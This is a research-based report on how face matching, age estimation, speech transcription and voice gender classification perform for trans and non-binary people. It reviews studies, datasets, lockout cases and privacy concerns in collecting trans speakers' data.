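Here x is the list of measurements from one image and µ is the average over all images. Aα is the part that stays constant for a person, Bβ is the part that depends on how long someone has taken hormones, and η is random noise. The method, borrowed from work on aging faces, learns the patterns A and B from images labeled with the person and the number of months on hormones. It then compares faces using only the constant part.

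The study used 29,475 images of the 13 people from the earlier collection whose videos stated the time since treatment began. The software learned from 900 images and tried to identify the person in each of the other 28,575. It was right 82.36% of the time, compared with 76.35% for a simple method that picks the most similar known image. Repeating the split ten times barely changed the results.

This is a modest result. Random guessing among 13 people would be right about 8% of the time, but searching among so few people is very easy, and the software still got more than one image in six wrong. It had also already learned from images of the same 13 people at different stages of treatment, whereas a passport gate has one photograph, perhaps from before treatment started. The study gives no false rejection rate at a fixed threshold, which someone choosing an identity check would need. It also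 had no comparison group of cis people filmed the same way over the same months, so it can't show how much of the error came from webcams.

The commercial products tested are now more than a decade old, and neural networks have replaced the texture methods. The 2023 survey *Periocular biometrics* still relies on the 2014 study for its account of gender transition. No test of current matchers on the same people before and after hormone therapy appears to have been published.

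### The videos behind the data

One reason for the gap may be how the images were collected and used. Trans people had posted the videos on YouTube to show one another what hormones do, often as a series of daily or monthly selfies. In The Verge's *Transgender YouTubers had their videos grabbed to train facial recognition software* (2017), a woman named Danielle said she shared hers because similar videos had helped her. She learned she was in the dataset only after her pictures had appeared in scientific papers. She called it a violation of privacy and said that some trans people, such as those in the military who aren't out, could become targets if identified.

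Ricanek told The Verge that the dataset consisted of links, not videos, that he had never shared it for commercial purposes, and that he had stopped giving access to it three years earlier. He said his team had tried to contact the people in the videos "as a courtesy" but might have included those who did not reply. He said he had wanted to know whether a terrorist could take hormones to get past face recognition at a border, and he apologized for any pain he had caused.

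Os Keyes, whose survey of gender classification papers appears above, and the librarian Jeanie Austin then checked this account against about 90 emails that the university released under a public records law. Keyes and Austin (2022) report in *Feeling fixes* that the emails and files contradicted much of it. Full copies of the videos were still available through a Dropbox link in April 2021. The team had approved all 16 recorded requests for the data, from 15 institutions in seven countries, and some recipients had passed the data on. Ricanek had said the videos carried licenses that allowed reuse, but Keyes and Austin found no such license on any video they could identify. In a 2015 email, Mahalingam told an outside researcher that the team had compiled the images without the subjects' written agreement.

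Ricanek gave a fuller defense in Vice magazine's *Facial Recognition Researcher Left a Trans Database Exposed for Years*. He said that he had written to everyone whose contact details he could find, that nobody had refused, and that a change of computer systems had destroyed the emails. The university confirmed that it had not required an ethics application, because the images came from a public website. That reasoning looks weak, because Keyes and Austin used the old links to reconstruct the profiles behind 29 videos and found names, email addresses or other accounts for 17 of them.

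Ricanek also argued that researchers have to work with the builders of face recognition to make it accurate for minorities, since its use will not stop. This argument has some merit, because a matcher that nobody has tested on trans faces may lock trans people out, and testing requires their photographs. But he could have asked for them, and Keyes wanted to know how many trans scholars had been involved. His stated purpose was also to stop people from evading recognition, which is a different aim from sparing trans customers failed logins, though the same improvement would serve both. A matcher that reliably links a woman to her photograph from before transition lets her into her bank account but also lets a stranger with that photograph find her.

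### Shifting the apparent sex of a face

Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020), in *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, examined whether commercial face-matching systems respond to apparent sex and race as people do. The study was not about transition, but its method avoided the need for trans volunteers. In July and August 2019, the researchers tested six systems, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Face++, and identified them only by number in the results so that nobody could rank the vendors.

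The researchers started with photographs of 132 women and 170 men. Software computed an average male face and an average female face, then added 120% of the difference between them in shape and color to each photograph. Each system then compared the altered image with an unaltered photograph of the same person from another camera, using the vendor's recommended threshold. The table also shows how often each system matched two photographs of the same person in a standard test, where one was a passport-style photograph taken some months before the other.

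| System | Ordinary pairs, months apart | Men altered to look female | Women altered to look male |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 100% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 83% | 93.5% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 91.7% |
| 5 | 77.5% | 42.9% | 30.3% |
| 6 | 83% | 99.4% | 97% |

Five of the six systems matched most of the altered faces. Systems 2 and 6 matched them more often than they matched ordinary pairs, so a few months and a change of camera lowered their match rates more than the change of apparent sex did. System 5 rejected most of the altered faces, but its threshold was strict for all faces, and a lower one would have suited it better. The paper gives no match rate for the same pairs left unaltered, so some of System 5's failures may not come from the alteration.

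The results for the women's faces are easier to interpret. One of the six systems also returned a sex label. It labeled all 132 altered women male, but it still labeled 41 of the 170 altered men male, some of whom had beards.

This result is only mildly encouraging for trans users. Hancock and colleagues write that the study has no implications for transgender people, because they do not know whether their alterations resemble the effects of hormones or surgery. The test may also have been too easy, because the software moved every face by the same amount in the same direction. This preserved whatever made a woman's face differ from the average woman's, which is roughly what a matcher relies on. Hormones and surgery change each face differently, and photos taken before and after transition also tend to differ by years of aging and a new haircut.

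Hancock and colleagues also note that a developer could add a rule declaring two images to be different people whenever their apparent sex differs, but they leave open whether that would be desirable. The rule would reject a trans person whom the system had correctly matched to an old passport photograph. Buyers would miss this problem if they tested the matcher without the rule.

### Lockouts

The best-documented failures outside a laboratory involve Uber. In 2016 the company began asking drivers to take selfies, which Microsoft's software compared with their photographs on file. CNBC's *Some transgender drivers are being kicked off Uber's app* (2018) describes the case of Janey Webb, a driver in Iowa who began her transition around the time she joined in October 2017. Webb uploaded new photographs as her face changed. Just before July 4, 2018, Uber deactivated her account because a new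 photograph did not match her driver's license. She drove two hours to the state's only support center, where staff told her the deactivation was a mistake. She lost about three days of work, including the holiday.

A second driver, Lindsay in Michigan, said she had also been suspended and had been prompted for a selfie roughly 100 times in a year and a half. Uber confirmed Webb's case but could not check Lindsay's because she withheld her full name. Queercents' *Uber deactivated transgender drivers' accounts* relays a Los Angeles Times report about Adrian Escobedo, a trans man whose license photograph predated his transition. He said Uber accused him of submitting fraudulent documents, banned him from delivering food, and reinstated him the day after the American Civil Liberties Union wrote to the company.

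In Webb's case, keeping the profile photograph current did not help, because Uber also held a license that she could not renew every few months. It's unclear how much of each decision was made by software and how much by staff, especially in Escobedo's case. Three cases are too few to estimate a rate. Uber did not say how often it runs the check, and nobody has published how many trans drivers it has locked out.

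Such checks are now used for far more than driving jobs. Kimery (2026), in *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale*, reports that Social Security has reached 105 million online accounts, with the identity services Login.gov and ID.me central to access. Google has begun prompting users to record a video selfie for getting back into a locked account, according to Landymore (2026), in *Google Now Asking For Users' Video Selfies to Verify Their Identities*. The dating app Tinder already requires a video selfie in California, Canada, Colombia and India, according to The Record's *Tinder to expand face verification tech to more states*. Tinder keeps an encrypted map of the face and uses it to verify new photographs, which could cause problems for a user who transitions after signing up.

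No published report from 2025 or 2026 appears to document a face matcher locking a trans person out of a digital identity, bank or dating account. This is weak evidence that such lockouts don't happen, because people who fail a selfie check seldom learn why and may not want to explain their transition to a journalist.

Other people with facial differences or changes in appearance do report failures. *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers* (Che, 2026) cites a survey of adults with facial differences, such as burns or craniofacial conditions. Of those who had tried passport e-gates, 58% said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. Some of these failures happen before matching, when the camera does not accept the face, and there is no reason to expect that problem after hormone therapy. BOOM's *AI facial recognition is denying food to pregnant women across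 India* describes a closer parallel, a young mother it calls Renu. She lost her food rations at 26 because the software could not match her with a photograph taken when she was 18.

Many identity problems that trans people report have nothing to do with face matching. NewsMeter's *Whose citizenship counts?* describes trans people in India who corrected their gender in one government database and found the old entry still in another, which even perfect face matching would not fix. Indian officials have also had to consider whether surgery affects matching. Biometric Update's *India decides biometric consistency means transgender people can update passports* reports on a case brought by a trans woman who wanted a new passport. One ministry said that sex reassignment surgery does not change a person's biometrics, and another wanted to check whether that was technically true. Surgery below the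 neck plainly does not change the face, but nobody has data on whether surgery on the brow or jaw affects face matching.

### Age estimation

In an age check, a model trained on faces of known age estimates age from a single image, so there is no stored photograph to go out of date. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, reported in 2026 that the average error on visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 to 3.1 years, with consistently larger errors for female faces. Vendors report smaller errors on their own data. Yoti (2025), a British age-check company, gives an average error of 1.3 years for children aged 6 to 12. Some errors could still be four or five years, so Yoti is wrong to say this average means these children would be estimated within 1.3 years of their age.

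Yoti also publishes results by skin tone and for males and females, but these don't show errors on trans people separately. Kayyali and Mithani (2025), in *Age Verification Is Locking Trans People Out of the Internet*, quote Keyes as saying that no research has examined how well age verification works on trans people. The surgical study by Alper and colleagues examined perceived age in 27 trans women, but its purpose was to learn what an operation changed, not whether the women would pass an age check.

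Keyes nonetheless expects a bias. Hormones alter the facial soft tissue that these systems rely on, and Keyes says that feminizing treatment can make people look younger, as can masculinizing treatment in practice. For trans men, a plausible conjecture is that a smaller jaw, smooth skin and a sparse beard on an otherwise male-looking face resemble a teenage boy's features more than a grown man's. But testosterone also coarsens the skin and eventually brings facial hair, which might raise the estimate, and the net effect could change between the first and fifth years of treatment.

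If the effect exists, it would matter most to people in their late twenties. Suppose the software estimates trans men's ages four years too low, and a site for adults requires other proof of age from anyone estimated to be under 25. The error would make no difference to a 20-year-old, who would need other proof anyway, or to a 45-year-old, who would pass with an estimate of 41. But a 27-year-old would be estimated at 23 and asked for proof he should not have needed. Yoti's usual alternatives are its identity app or an official document, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline*. If the site then compares his selfie with the photograph on that document, he also faces the problem of face matching after transition.

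## Testing speech transcription

Nobody appears to have published a test of transcription software on live recordings of speakers known to be trans. The closest is a 2024 study that compared men with people who gave their gender as "Other", but it included too few people in the second group to show whether the software makes more mistakes on their speech. Better recordings are hard to collect, partly because labeling a public recording "transgender" reveals to anyone who downloads it that the speaker is trans.

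### From sound to text

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) describes how transcription software used to have three parts. One matched the audio to speech sounds, another matched the sounds to written characters, and a third estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Current systems use a single network for all three tasks, trained on years' worth of recordings paired with transcripts. The best systems in 2005 had word error rates of 20% to 30%. The best one now has about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech.

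OpenAI's Whisper is a typical modern system. It cuts a recording into overlapping 25-millisecond slices, one starting every 10 milliseconds. An encoder turns the slices into vectors that represent each sound together with the sounds around it. A decoder then writes the transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the encoder's vectors and the text so far. Markers at the start specify which language to expect and whether to transcribe or translate. Each word in the transcript therefore depends partly on the sound and partly on which words usually follow the ones before it.

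Developers train such a network to make fewer mistakes across all the recordings. If one type of voice makes up a thousandth of the recordings, errors on that voice hardly affect the total, so the network can have an excellent average score and still transcribe that voice badly. Vowels are likely to be a problem. People tell "bet" from "bat" mainly by the resonances of the vocal tract, which are higher in a shorter tract. In most adult voices a low pitch comes with a long tract, but the trans men on testosterone described earlier had a pitch close to that of cis men and a shorter tract. A network trained on few such voices might confuse their vowels.

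This is only a hypothesis. Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings, which must include many unusual voices, and the surrounding words often make an unclear vowel identifiable. OpenAI, which makes Whisper, and Meta, which makes a similar system called SeamlessM4T, have not published the gender make-up of their training data.

The same argument predicts more errors for women wherever men dominate the training data, but the evidence is mixed. *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (2019) reports a word error rate of 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men on 70 hours of French broadcasts. The gap was significant only among people who spoke on air occasionally, not among presenters, so the pitch of women's voices can't be the whole explanation. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard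 and colleagues (2026) list some studies that found worse results for women, some that found better results, and some where the direction depended on the subgroup.

### Men and "Other"

Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), in *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, tested Whisper and SeamlessM4T in 19 languages on three public speech collections. In Common Voice and Fleurs, people read set texts aloud. VoxPopuli, which covers 11 of the languages, consists of speeches from the European Parliament. Only Common Voice, which is run by the non-profit Mozilla and accepts recordings from anyone with a microphone, let speakers choose "Other" instead of male or female.

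Error rates differ a great deal between languages, so the researchers measured the gap between two groups in relative terms:

E = 100 × (error rate for group A − error rate for group B) / error rate for group B

A gap of zero means equal error rates, and a positive gap means more errors for group A. If German men have a word error rate of 10%, a gap of 37.2 means the other group's rate is about 13.7%, or roughly one word wrong in seven instead of one in ten. If the men's rate is 2%, the same gap means 2.7%, a difference few users would notice. Attanasio and colleagues also make this point, and it is a reason to ask a vendor for the two error rates as well as the gap.

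Whether women or men had lower error rates depended on the language and the dataset. On average, women had lower error rates in Fleurs and VoxPopuli. Only five languages in Common Voice had enough "Other" speakers to compare with men. The table gives the gap between these two groups for each system, with men as group B, and the number of "Other" speakers listed in the paper's appendix.

| Language | "Other" speakers | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
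|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 8 | 4.68 | 52.76 |
| German | 17 | 37.20 | 17.19 |
| English | 33 | 0.00 | 38.70 |
| Spanish | 42 | −2.00 | 11.37 |
| French | 19 | 5.21 | −0.50 |

The gaps average 9% for Whisper and 24% for SeamlessM4T. Without German, Whisper's average falls to about 2%. On the same English speakers, Whisper made no more errors for the "Other" group than for men, while SeamlessM4T made 39% more. If these voices were hard to transcribe in general, both systems should have made more errors on them. Either the systems have different weaknesses or a few bad transcripts moved the averages.

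### Too few speakers

Attanasio and colleagues tested the gaps by resampling. They drew 40% of the smaller group's recordings and the same number from men, computed both error rates, and repeated this 1,000 times. They then compared the two sets of error rates with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. According to the paper, the "Other" groups held between 8 recordings (Catalan) and 86 (Spanish), so each Catalan resample would have contained about three. The true figure was probably a little higher, because the appendix lists eight Catalan speakers who contributed unequal numbers of recordings.

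A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the uncertainty in that difference, which shrinks as the number of measurements grows. Here every resample counted as a measurement. Suppose the resamples average 11% for "Other" speakers and 10% for men, and typically stray four points from their average. With 1,000 resamples on each side, the test's estimate of the uncertainty in the difference is 4 × √(2/1,000), or 0.18 points. The one-point gap is more than five times as large, so it counts as highly significant. But all the resamples came from the same few people, and a different eight Catalan speakers could easily have given an average several points higher or lower. Drawing 10,000 resamples would make the result look even more significant without adding any speakers.

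Herron and colleagues work out how many speakers a test needs. Recordings by one person are not independent of each other, so they recommend averaging the errors for each speaker first and then comparing speakers:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of speakers in each group, σ is the typical spread between speakers, and δ is the gap the tester wants to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With a spread of 15 percentage points and a gap of 10, the formula gives about 35 speakers per group. The paper describes a one-sided test, which would need only 28, but its figure of 35 matches the two-sided version. Of the five "Other" groups, only the Spanish one is that large. Detecting the gap between 10% and 13.7% in the German example would take about 255 speakers in each group. Extra recordings from the same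 people help only a little, because they don't reduce the differences between speakers.

The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to gender. Herron and colleagues show how this can happen in Fair-speech, a Meta dataset of 593 people speaking commands to a smart speaker. The error rate for men was twice that for women, but the gap was no longer significant when they compared only men and women matched by age, ethnicity, first language and economic background. Attanasio and colleagues did not match their "Other" speakers with men in this way. Speakers in Common Voice also read different sentences, so a few difficult names could raise the error rate of a small group.

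The label "Other" may cover trans and non-binary people along with anyone else who chose neither "male" nor "female". A trans man who chose "male" is in the comparison group. Even a solid result for "Other" would therefore be weak evidence about trans men and trans women.

Attanasio and colleagues call this part of their study exploratory, but they describe its results less carefully. In the discussion they write that the systems never favored people outside the two main categories, and in the conclusion they write "rarely". *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning about sample size but reports significantly worse performance for "Other" speakers across all the models tested. Three of the ten gaps in the table are zero or slightly in favor of "Other". The other seven point toward more errors for "Other" speakers, which is a good reason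 to run a proper test but doesn't reliably show how large the problem is.

### Pitch, loudness and pace

If unusual voices cause transcription errors, some property of the voice should predict those errors. Attanasio and colleagues measured pitch, loudness and speaking rate for men and women, leaving out the "Other" group because it was small. Men and women differed on these measures in most languages, and always on pitch. However, these differences were rarely associated with a larger gap in error rates between men and women. One of the exceptions was SeamlessM4T on VoxPopuli, where pitch correlated strongly with the gap. For individual recordings, the three measures together explained about 3% of the variation in error rates on average, and 20% at most. Grammar and names in the text explained about 9%.

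This weakens the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a trans woman's transcripts are less accurate because her pitch is lower than most women's. It doesn't test the version about vowels, because the researchers did not measure resonance. A study of men and women also can't show how accurately systems transcribe voices whose combination of features was rare in the training data.

Attanasio and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the vectors from Whisper's encoder, and it easily distinguished recordings of men from recordings of women. Across the 19 languages in Common Voice, the easier this was, the better Whisper did on women relative to men (the correlation was −0.65). So a system that outputs only text still holds information about the speaker's gender. They warn against using such classifiers to predict anyone's gender, and they did not apply theirs to the "Other" speakers.

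Their most practical suggestion for a buyer is to count unusable transcripts. If a transcript is useless once more than 20% of its words are wrong, Whisper's transcripts are useless for 40% of women's and half of men's Arabic recordings from Fleurs. For Dutch, the share is the same for women and men. A clinic could set its own limit and ask what share of trans patients' recordings would pass.

### Cloned voices

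A newer study, *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Francis, Netzorg and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing trans speakers, though it used imitations of their voices. The researchers gave six voice-cloning programs about ten seconds of speech from each of 14 trans and non-binary speakers and 14 comparison speakers, whom they assumed to be mostly cis. Each program then read 15 standard sentences in each cloned voice, and Whisper transcribed the recordings. The table gives the word error rates.

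| Cloning program | Trans and non-binary speakers | Comparison speakers |
|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| E2 TTS | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| CosyVoice2 | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Zonos | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| XTTS | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| LinaSpeech | 14.1% | 7.2% |

Francis and colleagues report a significant difference only for LinaSpeech. The difference for E2 TTS should also be significant at the usual 5% level, since its test statistic is larger than the one for F5-TTS, which narrowly missed that level. Neither result is reliable, because the tests treat sentences from the same voice as independent, which Herron and colleagues advise against, and each group has only 14 speakers.

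The errors could also come from the cloning. Sixteen listeners rated how closely the clones resembled the originals, on a scale from 0 to 100. LinaSpeech scored 39.9 for the trans and non-binary speakers and 58.9 for the others, so Whisper's errors may be due to poor synthesis rather than the speakers' voices. Cloning could also make an unusual voice easier to transcribe by moving it toward the average. Francis and colleagues cite research in which speech synthesis made gay voices sound less gay. Error rates for the live voices could therefore be higher or lower than for the clones.

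### Names and pronouns

Some of the errors that matter most to trans people have little to do with the voice. The software prefers likely words, and a newly chosen name or an uncommon pronoun is unlikely by definition. Suppose a speaker says "ze", a pronoun some non-binary people use. Older systems multiplied a score for the sound by a score for the word's likelihood. If "ze" scores 0.6 for sound and 0.0005 for likelihood, the product is 0.0003. "She" sounds similar, and with scores of 0.2 and 0.05 its product is 0.01, so the system writes "she". (These numbers are invented, and a modern network combines the two kinds of evidence without separate scores.)

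Text-only language models show the same preference. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) reports that when a sentence used a pronoun such as "xe" or "ze", nearly all the models tested tended to replace it, most often with "he" or "she". The models handled "they" better, though not as well as "he" and "she". The study used no audio and newer models may do better, so its results are a reason to test transcription on such pronouns rather than evidence of how transcription performs.

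In medicine, AI scribes record consultations and use the transcripts to draft clinical notes. A physician interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* described dictating a line before entering the room "just so it gets my pronouns right", because they were harder to change afterwards. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* lists misspelled names, incorrect pronouns and relatives' medical history attributed to the patient among the errors clinicians have to correct.

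These pronoun errors can occur even when every word of the transcript is right. In a consultation the patient says "I" and the doctor says "you", so there may be no "he" or "she" to transcribe, and the software has to supply one when it writes the note. A word error rate calculated on the transcript would miss the mistake. Neither study gives figures for trans patients, and no published test appears to count wrong names or pronouns for trans speakers. A hospital could do this by checking what share of its own unedited draft notes for trans patients had the wrong name or pronoun.

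### Who is in the recordings

Sheppard and colleagues examined six English speech collections that researchers use, or could use, to compare how well software serves different groups. All four researchers are affiliated with Meta, which made two of the collections. They also examined two collections that queer researchers made with their own communities. They use "queer" to mean LGBTQIA+, but the collections record gender and not sexual orientation, so the shares in the table count people whose gender labels identify them as trans, non-binary or similar.

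| Collection | Speakers | Gender labels | Queer share | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual Conversations v2 | about 5,567 | Five options | 1.44% | Testing only |
| Common Voice 22.0 | 94,911 | Four options | 0% | Training and testing |
| Edinburgh accents (EdAcc) | 122 | Own words | 0.82% | Training and testing |
| English Dialects | 120 | Male or female | 0% | Training and testing |
| Fair-speech | 593 | Male or female | 0% | Testing only |
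| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Male or female | 0% | Training and testing |
| MAGES | 14 | Own words | 100% | Training and testing, by arrangement |
| Palette of Transmasculine Voices | 20 | Own words | 45% | Neither |

The 0.82% in the Edinburgh collection is one person. Common Voice offers "non-binary" and "transgender" as options, but Sheppard and colleagues found nobody who had chosen either. This is hard to reconcile with the 33 English speakers labeled "Other" in the earlier version that Attanasio and colleagues used. Sheppard and colleagues don't explain the difference. Mozilla has since changed the options, and the old entries may not have carried over.

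Fair-Speech had non-binary participants, but the paper that introduced the dataset says there were too few of their recordings, and "we chose to not include them, to not show skewed results". Leaving a few people out of a published average is reasonable, but leaving them out of the dataset as well prevents other researchers from combining their recordings with those of speakers from elsewhere.

Sheppard and colleagues see four conflicts between the way AI researchers usually collect speech and what queer speakers may want. Scale conflicts with inclusion. Anyone can contribute to Common Voice, and it has 17 times as many speakers as Casual Conversations v2, but none are identifiable as trans. Efficiency conflicts with engagement, because a crowdsourcing platform can gather thousands of recordings faster than a researcher can earn a community's trust. Open access, which scientists value, conflicts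 with speakers' control over who uses their voices. Finally, fixed categories conflict with the way people describe themselves. Common Voice makes contributors choose between "male/masculine" and "transgender", which leaves a trans man no accurate answer and implies that he is not a man.

The two community collections avoid some of these problems but are small. Researchers recruited the 14 speakers in MAGES, the Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech corpus, by word of mouth and social media. Anyone who wants the recordings must first meet the lead researcher and explain why. The trans and non-binary voices in the cloning study came from MAGES. The Palette of Transmasculine Voices has 20 speakers with masculine identities, including cis men, trans men and non-binary people, and provides models for voice coaching. It is free to download, but its terms prohibit using it to train or test AI.

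For transcription, the most useful of the eight may be Casual Conversations v2, which lists trans men, trans women and non-binary people separately and permits testing. Its 1.44% amounts to about 80 people. Sheppard and colleagues consider shares like this too low for robust measurement, but whether they are depends on the size of the gap. With thousands of cis speakers to compare against, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, which halves the number of people needed in it. About 18 people would then be enough to detect a gap of ten percentage points, but detecting a gap between 10% and 13.7% would take about 127. Testing on this collection could therefore reveal a very large gap for trans speakers as a whole, but could not rule out a moderate one.

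### Recording trans speakers without outing them

In *Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026), Sheppard and colleagues point out that labeling a recording "transgender woman" outs the speaker, while the label "woman" reveals nothing a cis woman would usually hide. Removing a trans woman's name may not protect her, because speaker verification software could match the recording with a podcast or a voicemail. A large labeled collection could also help someone train software to pick out trans voices. The cloning programs needed only about ten seconds of speech, so anyone with the file could imitate her.

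Disguising the voices before release would reduce these risks but also remove the features that a transcription test is meant to examine. Francis and colleagues mention controlled access and secure storage as alternatives.

Sheppard and colleagues propose that speakers help design the data collection from the start. The first step is to settle which community the project serves and whom it may leave out. An existing network of queer AI researchers, for example, would overrepresent English speakers from wealthy countries. Members then decide together what kind of speech to record, who may use it, and how someone can withdraw a recording. They choose how to take part, whether by speaking, annotating or organizing, and whether they want payment or authorship in return. Each person keeps control of some decisions about their own voice, and the group can return to an earlier stage at any point.

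The closest precedent is StammerTalk, in which speech researchers who stutter collected recordings from other people who stutter. Participants wanted the collection made public, which shows that a community may prefer openness where outsiders might choose strict secrecy. But the core team designed the project without the speakers, and the privacy risks differ. A voice recording can't reveal a stutter to people who already know the speaker, but it could reveal to a trans person's colleagues that they are trans.

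Sheppard and colleagues have not yet used their proposed framework to build a collection. It also doesn't settle how to recruit enough speakers. MAGES and the Palette needed patient recruiting to reach 14 and 20 speakers, and a test that could detect a moderate gap needs more than a hundred. However, a trusted group could hold recordings without publishing them, run each vendor's software itself, and release only the error counts, so that several small collections could contribute to one result.

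## Testing voice gender classification and speaker verification

Unlike transcription software, voice gender classifiers and speaker verification systems judge who is talking. Both are right almost every time on standard recordings, but they did much worse in a test on trans speakers. That test used three voice teachers who changed their voices on purpose, so it doesn't measure how often these systems fail for ordinary users.

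### The cues in a voice

Pitch is the best-known cue to a speaker's gender. Another is resonance, the way the throat, mouth and nose strengthen some frequencies more than others. Phoneticians call these strengthened frequencies formants and number them from the lowest up. A longer vocal tract lowers all of them, but speakers can raise them by spreading their lips or moving the tongue forward. Voice teachers also work on weight, which is how heavy or buzzy a voice sounds and depends on the vibrating mass of the vocal folds.

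*Voice gender diversity* (Rosi and McGettigan, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of trans and non-binary voices. Pitch was the best predictor of whether listeners heard a voice as feminine. Formants usually mattered too, although one study found no effect. In one study of whispered speech, which has no pitch because the vocal folds don't vibrate, the second formant was a key predictor.

A current classifier can use a speaker embedding instead of measurements of these cues. The embedding is a vector produced by a network trained to tell people apart. Embeddings also carry information about gender, so a very small second network can turn them into a gender label. Jain and Wang (2021), in *Inclusive Speaker Verification with Adaptive Thresholding*, built one with 67,716 parameters, about a hundredth of the size of the network that produced the embeddings. It correctly labeled all 4,715 recordings of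 the 40 speakers in a standard test set.

Trans speakers are harder to classify when their cues point in different directions. Suppose a simple classifier places each cue on a scale from 0 (the average cis man) to 1 (the average cis woman) and labels a voice "female" if the result is above 0.5. The trans men on testosterone whom Hodges-Simeon and colleagues recorded had an average pitch of 116.8 Hz and a vocal tract length of 15.7 cm. Their places on the two scales are:

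pitch: (116.8 − 110.6) / (192.5 − 110.6) = 0.08

vocal tract length: (16.9 − 15.7) / (16.9 − 15.0) = 0.63

If the two cues count equally, the result is 0.35 and the label is "male". If vocal tract length gets more than about 76% of the weight, the label is "female". The two cues agree in most cis voices, so training on cis voices gives the software little information about how to weight them when they conflict.

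The gap between men's and women's pitch also varies by language. *Can acoustic measurements predict gender perception in the voice?* (Martinho, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which the averages are nearly equal in Wu Chinese, fairly close in Danish and further apart in Russian. A classifier trained on English might therefore rely too heavily on pitch when applied to Danish speech.

Speech researchers have mostly assumed there are only two genders, as Keyes found in research on faces. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, read 107 papers on speech and gender or sex from Interspeech, a major speech conference, published between 2013 and 2023. Ninety-two treated gender or sex as binary, and 79 didn't define either term. Twelve were about classifying gender from speech.

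### Recordings of trans and non-binary speakers

In *Nonbinary American English speakers encode gender in vowel acoustics*, Hope, Ward and Lilley (2023) asked 13 non-binary people to record 400 sentences each. The speakers also rated themselves from 0 to 100 on separate scales for male, female and "other" gender identity, and on three more for gender expression.

The speakers' average pitch was 168.6 Hz, between the usual averages for men (107 to 132 Hz) and women (196 to 224 Hz). Individual averages ran from 118 to 224 Hz, and the speakers at both ends described themselves as transmasculine, a word for people recorded as female at birth whose gender is masculine or partly so. A classifier that relied on pitch would probably label one male and the other female.

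Pitch didn't correlate significantly with any of the six ratings, but some formants did after correcting for each speaker's vocal tract length. In the vowel [o], the second formant was higher in people who rated themselves more female (correlation 0.75) and lower in those who rated themselves more male (−0.70). In [i], the vowel in "see", the second formant was lower in people who rated themselves more female, so a classifier that treated every high formant as feminine would get this vowel wrong.

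These correlations are only leads for further research. Hope and colleagues compared 21 acoustic measures with six ratings and found eleven significant correlations out of 126, where about six would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

In one study from Rosi and McGettigan's review, 30 cis listeners rated recordings of 15 non-binary people, seven trans men, seven trans women, 15 cis men and 15 cis women on scales from male to female and from masculine to feminine. The non-binary speakers were rated less female and feminine than the cis women, but more so than every other group, including the trans women. Only seven trans women took part, but other studies in the review also found that listeners often hear trans women's voices as more masculine than cis women's. A classifier that perfectly reproduced these listeners' judgments would still mislabel many trans women.

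Listeners also seem to use more cues when they judge trans voices. Martinho and colleagues recorded 47 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese, 25 of them trans or non-binary, and had 236 people rate the voices. When the speakers recited a poem, two to four acoustic measures predicted the ratings cis speakers received, depending on who was listening. Seven or eight measures, including speaking rate and vocal effort, predicted the ratings trans and non-binary speakers received.

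### Three teachers, 79 voices

Netzorg, Cote and colleagues (2024), in *Speech After Gender*, tested both kinds of software on three trans-feminine voice teachers, all co-authors of the paper, who can change these cues at will. (Trans-feminine people were recorded as male at birth and have a feminine or partly feminine gender.) Each teacher read six sentences in up to 27 voices, one for every combination of low, medium and high pitch, resonance and weight. One teacher left out two combinations to avoid vocal strain, so the resulting Versatile Voice Dataset has 79 voices and 14.5 minutes of speech. The teachers each decided what low, medium and high meant, and one of them sounded as if she were yawning when all three cues were low.

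The researchers took embeddings from two free programs, NeMo and SpeechBrain, and trained a gender classifier on each. The classifiers were 99.1% and 97.0% accurate on a standard set of recordings. On the teachers' voices, each classifier's predictions for each speaker ranged from almost certainly female to almost certainly male. The table gives the average probability of "male" for each combination of pitch and resonance, with NeMo first and SpeechBrain second.

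| Pitch | Low resonance | Medium resonance | High resonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 61%, 61% | 60%, 46% | 51%, 38% |
| Medium | 58%, 56% | 50%, 41% | 40%, 29% |
| High | 52%, 55% | 48%, 40% | 32%, 25% |

Resonance made more difference than pitch. Going from low to high resonance cut the probability of "male" by an average of 16 percentage points in NeMo and 27 in SpeechBrain, while going from low to high pitch cut it by 13 and 8. The teachers set these steps by ear, so a step in resonance may have been larger than a step in pitch. Still, software may keep labeling a trans woman male if she raises only her pitch.

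Speaker verification was also much less accurate on the teachers' voices. Both programs had equal error rates below 1% on VoxCeleb1, a standard benchmark made from celebrity videos, but on the teachers' voices the rates were 21.5% for NeMo and 29.0% for SpeechBrain. At the threshold where the two kinds of error are equally common, NeMo rejected more than one in five pairs of recordings by the same teacher and accepted the same share of pairs by different teachers. The rates were 0.64% and 1.26% on another collection that neither program had trained on, so unfamiliar recordings don't explain the difference.

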